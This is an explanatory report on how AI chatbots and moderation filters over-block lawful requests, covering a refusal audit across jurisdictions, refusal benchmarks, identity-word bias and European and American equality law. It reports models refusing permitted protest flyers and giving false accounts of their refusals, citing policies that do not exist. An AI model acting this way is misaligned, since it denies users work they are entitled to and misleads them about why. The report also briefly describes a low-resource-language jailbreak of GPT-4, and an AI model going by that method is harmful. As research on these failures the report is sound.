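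The researchers chose ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each jurisdiction, the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They asked ten models from six companies for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target. Three more prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified violence or satirised it. The researchers sent every prompt five times in March 2026 and received 13,524 usable responses.

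The researchers sent all the queries in English from an Australian internet address, mostly to servers in the United States. No Thai or Saudi law therefore applied to the imagined user. The researchers also switched off the cloud companies' separate filters, so the results concern the models themselves.

The audit counted a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral as a refusal, so it covers the most obvious form of redirection. The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of a refusal were between about 3 and 27 times as high for the restrictive group. The classifiers that sorted the responses agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample, so their errors are too rare to explain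 the difference.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

(The Board calls the last model Claude Sonnet 4. Its separate table on Taiwan also gives Gemini 3 Flash refusals that the text says never happened. The numbers match the text if one swaps the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, so this is probably a labelling mistake.)

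When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not criticise him or violate "lèse-majesté laws", which make insulting royalty a crime. Those laws do not apply to a person in Brisbane who wants to protest outside the Thai consulate.

Models also cited policies that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and once said it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests about Xi Jinping, and in one reply said it was neutral and did not produce protest flyers, but it wrote all five about Trump. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. But a user who sees only the refusal about Erdoğan has no reason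 to doubt the explanation, and would probably not think to test it by asking for a flyer about King Charles.

The models refused 41% of the requests for opinions in both groups. The Board thinks this reflects each company's general decision on whether its models should take political positions. Such a decision is easier to defend than refusing to help with a flyer, because a user who asks what a chatbot thinks of the Turkish government isn't asking for help expressing their own view. Refusal rates for violent material were also nearly the same, at 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

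The opinions did differ between restrictive and permissive governments. Models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive governments. DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 opinions about China's authorities, all favourable. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded no failures among those answers.

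### Why the cause remains unknown

The Board looked only at the models' outputs, so it could not tell whether the pattern of refusals came from training data, safety training, a deliberate restriction, or some combination of these.

The choice of jurisdictions adds to the uncertainty because places that punish criticism differ from the others in many ways besides law. Protest is more dangerous there, and the government produces more of the available writing about itself. A model that had learned to protect users from arrest might refuse the same flyers as a model that had learned to obey Thai law. Protecting users would be a more respectable reason to refuse, but a warning about the danger would protect a user in Bangkok without denying the flyer to a user in Brisbane.

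Laws alone don't explain all of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Perhaps it had learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces laws against insulting him.

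*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* that supports the explanation based on training texts. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is generally not considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers think governments affect chatbots by influencing the published text that models learn from, and found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. But the Oversight Board asked its questions in English, so the finding doesn't explain the refused flyers.

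Someone with access to a model before and after its safety training could compare the two versions, and a company could publish any government requests it had followed. The Board recommends that companies disclose such requests and tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer. According to Tang, none of the companies the Associated Press contacted about the study replied immediately.

### Newer models in 2026

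More recent models seldom refuse political requests outright. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares several on a test of political even-handedness. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. Grok 4 refused nothing in the 2025 audit, but that audit used different prompts, so the increase doesn't prove that xAI has tightened its filter. When asked for only one side of an argument, the models added caveats or counterarguments 27% to 42% of the time. Users may have to edit the text before using it, but the additions aren't redirection if the response still includes the argument they asked for.

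Other tests use harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. Two widely used collections are XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't. Refusal rates depend heavily on the collection. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but between 15% and 45% of those in a newer set called FalseReject. Developers have had years to train models on the older examples, so a low refusal rate on XSTest is no longer strong evidence that a model accepts harmless requests.

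In the same work, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 on the hardest part of OR-Bench, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the over-blocking, and Anthropic could not remove that share by retraining the model alone. An audit that switches off separate filters, as the Oversight Board's did, would miss blocks of this kind.

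Context can reduce or increase over-blocking. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests, using recordings in which the words sound harmful but the background shows that they are not. One version of Gemini 2.5 refused 66% of them. Every model refused less when the recording came with a written description of the background. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models, of the kind an institution can run on its own computers, became more likely to refuse when the prompt mentioned legal authority. A court clerk who explains why they need a description of a crime may therefore be more likely to be refused than one who just asks for it.

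### What a sound measure needs

GPT-5 refused 20% of The Future of Free Speech's prompts and 1.2% of AI Watchman's Wikipedia pages in roughly the same weeks of 2025. These figures can both be right, because the researchers chose the prompts for being controversial, while the pages were encyclopedia articles. Neither figure is a false-block rate for ordinary use, which would require a random sample of real user requests that only the provider has. Difficult prompts are still worth testing, since a random sample might contain very few requests on a subject such as Taiwan, but an auditor should report results from the two kinds of test separately.

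Auditors also have to decide which refusals are mistakes, which depends partly on the provider's own rules. Outsiders often can't tell what those rules permit. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba prohibited misinformation without defining it. If GPT-5 refuses a request for a post about the laboratory leak, the filter may have misapplied OpenAI's rules, or the rule it applied may be too broad. Either problem restricts the user's expression, but the provider should fix the filter in the first case and change the rule in the second.

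Some refusals are right even though the content is lawful. Greene and Shapiro generated questions automatically, and some of the resulting requests were for posts suggesting that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. The models often redirected these requests. An open refusal would have been better, but few people would want a provider to make its models comply every time. A model with no safeguards would do well on a test made up only of harmless requests. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick in the Oversight Board's test, but they refused just under three quarters of the requests for violent material about the authorities, while every other model refused more than 90%. Auditors should therefore send harmful requests as well and report under-blocking alongside over-blocking.

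Auditors can test whether a filter reacts to politics or to danger by comparing similar requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) matches political requests with non-political ones of the same severity. If a model refuses to help organise a protest but helps to organise an equally disruptive street party, the risk of disruption can't be the reason. Two reviewers code each answer, which is slower but more reliable than using an AI judge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that AI judges reported political framing two to three times as often as human readers did. An audit that has to use an AI judge should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for every model and type of request, and publish the error rates.

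Repeating the test is the most expensive requirement. GPT-4.1 had repeated the page "Anti-abortion movements" in AI Watchman's regular test, but refused it 75 times when Dai and colleagues tried it 100 times, so a single attempt can misclassify a page that the model usually refuses. They estimate that running their test once a week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees, and that enough repetition to measure the variation could raise this a hundredfold. A university would struggle to pay over a million dollars a year. A provider could run the same test on its own computers before each release, and could also have people check a random sample of the requests its filters had blocked to see how many were harmless.

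## How a filter can discriminate between groups

A provider that checks a sample of its blocked requests will learn how many were harmless, but not whether some users have far more harmless requests blocked than others. Suppose two groups of users, A and B, each send a chatbot 10,000 messages that its rules permit. The same filter checks them all with the same threshold and wrongly blocks 100 of group A's messages (1%) and 300 of group B's (3%). The overall false-block rate is 2%, which matches neither group's rate. If the errors are independent, a member of group A who sends 20 permitted messages has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked, and a member of group B has a 46% chance.

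Nobody intended to treat group B worse, but the gap may still be unlawful, depending largely on what the group's members have in common and where they live.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. A chatbot would discriminate directly if it explained to most users how a lock works but refused when a user mentioned being Black.

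Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. A filter that blocks every message containing a racial slur applies the same rule to everyone. But some Black users have reclaimed such a word as a term of friendship or pride among themselves, so the filter blocks messages of theirs that other users would not write.

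In EU law a provider can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. It has almost no such defence for direct discrimination by race. Neither kind requires bad intent, so a provider can't excuse itself by pointing out that the model learned the pattern from its training data.

Group B would usually claim indirect discrimination, and the defence is similar to the proportionality test for restrictions on expression. If the provider could reasonably cut the 300 wrongful blocks without letting more harm through, the current filter is not necessary.

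A user also has to show that the gap exists. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the race directive, national rules may allow statistics as evidence. Once a user establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the provider has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get because the provider holds the data. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's file, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. An outside audit can supply this evidence if its sample is large enough. With 100 messages from each group instead of 10,000, the expected result would be one wrongful block in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

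### Which traits the law covers

The race directive prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, and goods and services available to the public. A chatbot open to anyone should count as a service, probably even if it is free, because the Court of Justice has accepted advertising as payment for an online service. The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality.

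The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), the sex directive, also covers goods and services, but not education or "the content of media and advertising". A school's homework assistant therefore falls under the race directive but not the sex directive. A chatbot's refusal to serve women would concern access to a service, but if its filter blocked more stories about women than about men, the provider could argue that the media exclusion applies. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are media content, and a broad reading of the exclusion would put much of what a filter does outside the directive.

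EU equality directives protect people from discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, but not in shops or on websites. The Commission proposed closing this gap in 2008, but the member states have to agree unanimously and have not done so. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission planned to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 and revived it that July. In a later letter to ministers, the Commission said that the European Parliament and a large majority of member states had supported the proposal, and that it was a priority for 2026.

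A filter that wrongly blocks gay users three times as often as others probably breaches no EU equality directive if they use it at home, but it may breach one if their employer requires them to use it at work. Transgender users may be better protected, because the Court of Justice has treated discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination since *P v S* (1996).

National law often goes further. Germany's equal treatment act covers religion, disability, age and sexual identity in everyday mass transactions, which should include a standard chatbot subscription. Spain's 2022 equality law covers more grounds, including language and any other personal or social condition.

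American federal law is much narrower. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin, but not sex, in places such as hotels and restaurants. Courts have been reluctant to apply it online. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued because AOL had not stopped other users from abusing Muslims in its chat rooms, and the court held that a chat room is not a place of public accommodation. Another federal statute, Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but only if it is intentional. California's Unruh Act covers all businesses and many more traits, but also generally requires intent. So group B would usually have no claim in the United States over an unintended gap. A provider could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination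 law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

All these laws protect people, while filters mostly react to what a text mentions. *CHEZ* (2015) helps connect the two. A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district. The Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma rely on the race directive because the practice disadvantaged her too. A novelist of any origin whose stories about Roma families keep getting blocked could try the same argument.

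It is less certain that treating languages or dialects differently counts as ethnic discrimination. *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, part of a handbook on European non-discrimination law, quotes the Court's description of ethnic groups as sharing nationality, faith, language, culture and traditions. A filter that works poorly for Romani speakers may therefore disadvantage an ethnic group. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and a provider could argue the same about language.

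### Identity words as signs of abuse

Classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled abusive or harmless. The word "gay" often appears in insults online, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro et al., 2024) measured the effect in five commercial moderation services. The study used about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts suited to generative AI, such as film and television summaries. For each of nine identity groups, it divided the false-block rate for texts about the group by the rate for the whole collection. (For group B in the example, this ratio would be 3% / 2% = 1.5.) Most services had a ratio of two or three for at least one group. Every service performed badly on texts about non-Christian religions.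 The reasons for wrongful flags often matched stereotypes; for example, services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm.

The worst ratio in the study, however, was for men. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged texts about men in the generative AI collection at five times its overall rate. Anthropic's moderation prompt wrongly flagged about a quarter of these texts, about three times its overall rate. Of 50 wrongful flags by Anthropic's prompt that the researchers sampled from that collection, 32 involved violence, so the result may reflect the violence in action films more than any reaction to men.

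*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services with more than five million queries. Part of the audit compared 34 pairs of terms by swapping one for the other in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a term for a majority group with one for a minority usually raised the sentence's score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that is enough to block a harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.3. But terms for Latino people often scored lower than the term for white people, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

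More recent filters have the same weakness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three that check a model's prompts and answers. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. A group can therefore lose out twice, when a developer removes texts about it from the training data and when a filter blocks the finished model's answers.

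Some of the flagged sentences may deserve blocking, so these rates don't measure false blocks. The comparison also covers only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. This matters most for the audit's largest gap, where Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. A simple list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same sentences about Central Americans, so many of them may come from pornographic pages. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the three newer filters flagged. This supports the claim that the filters block too much, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

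### Reclaimed slurs, dialects and less-used languages

A filter usually has no information about who wrote a reclaimed slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, and an older toxicity classifier, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had labelled each post. WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly every hateful use.

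The other systems did only slightly better. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Scores across all three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system scored below zero for the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, both after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt.

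The filters had a harder task than the human labellers, because the labellers had been asked to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. WildGuard's designers also built it for chatbot conversations, not standalone posts. But a chatbot user who wants help with song lyrics or dialogue for a play could encounter the same filter, and would have no obvious way to indicate who is speaking.

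The concern about dialect is older. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of wrongful flags by hand and attributed 7% of those from OpenAI and Amazon to dialect, but only 1% of those from Google. These shares don't show how often dialect speakers get blocked, because they leave out the harmless dialect messages that went through.

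Chat models may react to dialect in the opposite way. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who stated their race with users whose dialect implied it, using Google's Gemma-3-12B. On 706 prompts that the model sometimes refused, it refused far less often when only dialect signalled the user's identity. The result covers one small model and prompts chosen because its behaviour varied, but it suggests that a fix for dialect in a separate classifier could be unnecessary, or even harmful, in the chat model behind it.

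Filters can work less well in less-used languages because there is less text to train them on. The Council of Europe notes that English is overrepresented in training data, and that speakers of languages with little data have less equal access to good information as a result. A filter trained mostly on English also has few examples of abuse or harmless talk in, say, Zulu to learn from. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with fewer than 1% in English but with 53% in Zulu. That model is long obsolete, and the test measured only under-blocking. It is much less clear how often current filters wrongly block harmless Zulu, and a low refusal rate would not be reassuring if the filter cannot interpret the language.

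### What users reveal about themselves

A model can also change its answer because of something the user said earlier. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short user biography, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. Across more than 225,000 requests, politics made the largest difference. The model refused 76% of conservative requests when the biography described a liberal and 44% when it described a conservative. It refused 68% of liberal requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals.

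The filter's refusals also seemed to vary with users' likely politics. The more conservative an American football team's supporters were, the more the filter's refusals to its fans resembled its refusals to conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals overall, although discrimination laws don't generally cover support for a sports team.

The findings on protected traits are weaker. Women, younger users and Asian Americans got more refusals when they asked for restricted information. But each group consisted of only five biographies, which ChatGPT had written, and the women's biographies mentioned their sex while the men's did not. For this type of request, two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group also produced significantly different refusal rates. Some of the gaps may therefore come from the particular biographies.

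Later work has found similar behaviour in other models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of political questions when the biography suggested a conservative, 1.6 times the rate for a liberal. The gap between the races with the highest and lowest refusal rates was larger, at 17 percentage points.

If such a gap remains when only the stated race changes, it looks like direct discrimination under the race directive, because the model treats the same question differently on account of the user's race. The provider would then have almost no grounds to justify it, even though nobody at the company chose the result. The Charter also lists political opinion as a protected ground, but neither directive on goods and services does.

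Memory features make this more serious. The Council of Europe says that many products retain details from past conversations that reveal a user's identity, and warns against treating users differently because of them. A user who mentions her religion while asking for a recipe could have a request refused months later because of it, without realizing the connection.

### The same group silenced and unprotected

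One might expect a filter that is too suspicious of words like "gay" or "Muslim" to protect gay people and Muslims especially well. Often it doesn't, because much hatred avoids those words. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such veiled hate, and on HateXplain, a collection of short posts with more explicit language:

| Service | Veiled hate missed (ToxiGen) | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (HateXplain) |
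|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 75.4% | 42.3% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| Google Cloud | 35.5% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 41.1% |

Flagging harmless speech and missing hateful speech have much the same cause. A service that relies on identity words will flag a gay man who describes his wedding, and miss a sentence that calls people like him a danger to children without naming the group. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "lucky" and "health" also helped hateful sentences get through.

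People with disabilities were among the worst affected. Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences about some groups, including disabled people, while most other services often missed hatred against them. Wisniak reports a similar pattern at Facebook, where an internal investigation found that some of the most harmful posts left online targeted Black people, while the company disproportionately removed hateful posts about white people.

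Filters can protect some minorities more than other groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models refused to write harmful content about different groups. All the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected nationalities. Developers may have concentrated on the groups that people attack most, which is a sensible priority but leaves groups such as Taoists with less protection.

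Fasching and Lelkes compared how seven systems judged the same hateful sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems agreed more on race, gender and sexual orientation than on groups defined by education, interests or class. A business that switches filter suppliers may therefore unintentionally change which groups are protected.

Equality law deals with under-blocking less directly. Both EU directives treat harassment as discrimination and define it as unwanted conduct related to race or sex that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity and creating a hostile environment. If a chatbot repeatedly answered a Roma user with racist jokes, the effect might be enough to count as harassment. If it wrote the jokes for somebody else who then posted them, that person would be the more obvious defendant.

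### Three ways to narrow the gap

To compare remedies, the invented example needs some harmful messages too. Suppose each group also sends 1,000 messages that the filter should stop, and it catches 900 of them. The provider could loosen the threshold for everyone, set a separate threshold for each group, or retrain the classifier on better data. The results might look like this:

| Filter | Wrongful blocks, A | Wrongful blocks, B | Harmful messages missed, A | Harmful messages missed, B |
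|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Looser threshold for all | 50 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold per group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Better training data | 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

A provider can loosen the threshold within hours and at little expense. This prevents 150 wrongful blocks for group B, but B still has three times as many as group A, and 200 more harmful messages get through, some of which will be abuse aimed at B. Chance and Chang saw something similar when they told ShieldGemma, a Google filter, that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. The filter's results improved because it had been flagging too much, not because it had learned to tell the two apart.

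Setting a separate threshold for each group gives A and B the same false-block rate, which a single threshold cannot do as long as harmless messages from B tend to score higher. However, the provider then treats equal scores differently, so the filter might allow a message that scores 0.75 from group B but block one with the same score from group A. The filter also misses more of B's harmful messages than of A's. Researchers use the term "equalised odds" for equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. Changing thresholds will not usually achieve this if the classifier is less accurate on one group's messages.

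Which kind of equality matters more depends on what the scores mean. If a score of 0.75 means the same risk of harm in both groups, the member of group A has a fair complaint. But if the classifier adds 0.24 whenever it sees the word "gay", the same score means less risk in a message from a gay user, and a single threshold holds gay users to a stricter standard.

The stronger objection is practical, because the provider would have to know each sender's group before the filter could apply the right threshold. It would have to ask every user about their race or sexual orientation, or guess from their names and dialect. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such information without explicit consent or another special ground. Guesses would be wrong for many people, and anyone who wanted a looser filter could claim to belong to group B. Measuring the gap between groups is much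 less intrusive, because a few thousand volunteers are enough.

A separate threshold by race would also be direct discrimination against the members of group A whose messages it blocks. The race directive lets member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages, but it doesn't clearly give a private company the same freedom. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even on accurate statistics. American law has confronted almost exactly this remedy in hiring: since 1991 it has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests. (Settings that differ openly by age or profession raise other questions.)

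Better training data is the only one of the three that addresses the cause, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. If the classifier is trained on enough harmless sentences containing "gay", it stops treating the word as good evidence of abuse. Labelling 300 posts for the reclaimed-slur collection took at least 10,500 answers, because at least five community members answered seven questions about each post. Even with better data, a classifier can't judge every sentence from its text alone, since the same sentence may be friendly from one writer and hateful from another.

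There is some evidence that working to reduce this bias helps. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had done so for years with its Perspective service, and in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, Perspective's worst ratio was 1.58, well below those of the other services. But it also missed three quarters of the veiled hate in ToxiGen, so its good result may come partly from flagging less. Google is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing it with language models.

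A provider that can't wait for new data could add a second check on blocked messages. If the check reverses 90% of the wrongful blocks in both groups, A is left with 10 and B with 30. The ratio is unchanged, but 270 of group B's original 300 wrongful blocks have been reversed. If the second model misclassifies group B's messages in the same way as the first and reverses only 60% of the group's wrongful blocks, B is left with 120 against A's 10. The total would still have fallen from 400 to 130, and a provider that looked only at the total would not notice that the ratio had risen from three to twelve.

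## Whether filter settings may differ between groups of users

Groups A and B ended up with different false-block rates by accident. Providers and their business customers also vary filters on purpose, often with good reason, since a hospital needs fuller answers about drugs than a shoe shop does. Equality law doesn't require everyone to have the same filter. But some differences need a justification, and how strong it must be depends on which trait separates the users and who chose the setting. (Age raises problems of its own.)

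### Five routes to a different answer

Suppose a chatbot normally answers questions about morphine in general terms but gives some users exact doses. A user could turn on exact doses in a menu, or her hospital could turn them on for everyone who uses its service. She could enter her registration number to prove that she is a nurse. The provider could turn them on for a whole country, perhaps because the regulator there publishes the same doses. Or the software could infer from her vocabulary and past questions that she is probably a nurse.

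Differences in filter settings are easiest to justify when users choose the settings themselves. They know that the setting exists and can change it back, and the provider doesn't have to find out anything about them. But a switch that anyone can use won't stop someone with bad intentions, so it suits swearing or gore better than instructions for a weapon. It also isn't much of a choice if the provider starts one group on the strict setting and everyone else on the loose one.

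A filter rule set by a business customer is usually defensible too, because the purpose of the service explains it. A recipe app that declines to discuss football, for example, does its users little harm. However, the people who use a service often didn't choose it, and a patient or pupil can't overrule the filter settings of a hospital or school.

Proof of a profession is useful because it is evidence about the individual. But checking it takes time and personal data, and requiring it excludes people who need the answer but lack the documents. A rule based on location ignores the individual, but it is fairly easy to apply and treats everyone in the country alike. However, where people live can also reveal a lot about who they are.

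Filter settings based on inferred traits are the hardest to justify because users don't know what the software has inferred about them and so can't correct it. The software might mistake someone in despair who has spent weeks reading nursing forums for a nurse and give them dangerous details, or withhold those details from a real nurse who writes in her third language. Inferring religion or sexual orientation is also subject to the EU's stricter rules on sensitive data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that these rules also cover information that reveals such traits indirectly.

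### What OpenAI and Anthropic let people change

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

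OpenAI's highest rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, are fixed for everyone. Only OpenAI can vary the next level, for example based on the user's age (OpenAI, 2025). Developers or users can override the defaults below that. For instance, OpenAI generally wants the model to "roast" users who ask for it, despite a default policy against abuse.

The lowest level consists of guidelines that can be overridden without an explicit request. In the 2025 version, the user's history could be enough to override them, so inference already had a small official role. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new version has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising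 or overriding the details of a request. This makes sense when the model remembers that someone is a vegetarian, but not when it withholds information because of a remembered trait.

OpenAI gave developers broad latitude in 2025 because it expected services with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. This argument is reasonable for a recipe app but weak for a school, where pupils can't switch to a competitor's assistant for their homework. OpenAI also encouraged business customers to follow its transparency promises but didn't require it, partly because users could always turn to ChatGPT itself. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that developers could also override the default of neutrality, although intentional deception violated the usage policies.

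The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar structure. A business customer can restrict Claude to certain tasks, change its defaults and give users more or less freedom to adjust them. Claude should follow unusual restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. But customers can't remove certain protections for users. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users. This last protection depends on local law, so it adds little where the law permits the discrimination.

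### A test for different settings

A provider or business customer that wants to treat two groups differently can check its rule with four questions:

1. Are the users in a comparable situation, given what the rule is for?
2. Does the law protect the trait that separates them, or does that trait stand in for a protected one?
3. Does the difference serve a legitimate aim, and is there evidence of the danger?
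4. Would a rule about individuals, or about what they do, work as well?

The answer to the second question largely determines how much the last two matter, because EU law allows almost no justification for direct racial discrimination.

The Court of Justice dealt with all four issues in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). CHEZ had mounted electricity meters out of reach on pylons in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, but at 1.70 metres in other districts. The company said it wanted to stop people from tampering with meters and tapping the supply. Anelia Nikolova, the shopkeeper who had complained, thought her bills were too high but couldn't read her meter to check. To take a reading, customers could ask for a vehicle with a lifting platform or pay for a second meter indoors.

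The Court held that all of a distributor's customers in a town are, in principle, in a comparable situation, because they all need to monitor their consumption. CHEZ's rule applied to a whole district and also affected non-Roma residents, but it would still be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it because most of the residents were Roma. The Court pointed to several signs of such a motive. CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of the tampering, the company replied that it was "common knowledge".

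Even without that motive, the practice could be indirect discrimination. CHEZ would then have to prove that the tampering had happened and that the risk continued. According to Bulgaria's equality commission, other distributors had returned their meters to normal height and used other methods to prevent tampering, which suggested that the pylons weren't necessary. The Court of Justice added that the practice seemed disproportionate in any case, because it treated a whole district as suspects although most residents had done nothing wrong. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

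A chatbot provider could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it notices that many requests for forged bank letters come from one mainly Roma district, and sets the fraud filter to its strictest level for every account there. A resident who wants help disputing a bank charge is in the same situation as any other bank customer. The provider would need figures to show that the problem was real, and would still have to explain why it didn't restrict only the accounts that had asked for forgeries. Residents would also find the rule harder to discover than CHEZ's customers did, because the meters in Dupnitsa were in plain view.

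### Nurses and security researchers

EU equality directives don't prohibit discrimination by profession, so a provider can usually give verified nurses fuller answers about doses than it gives anonymous users. Their situations differ somewhat, even when both ask how much morphine stops a patient's breathing. The nurse gives the drug at work, has training and could lose her registration if she misused the answer. Preventing poisonings is also a legitimate aim for treating the two differently.

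Deciding what everyone else should get is harder. A man caring for his dying father at home may have to give him morphine through the night, and he needs to know the safe limit at least as urgently as a nurse who can ask a pharmacist. The prescription and the leaflet in the box already tell him some of this. OpenAI also promised in 2025 that people would have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, one of the "red-line principles" that Mowshowitz says the new version leaves unchanged. The provider should therefore give everyone the usual limits and the signs of an overdose. It could reserve more specialised material, such as tables for converting doses between opioids, for verified staff.

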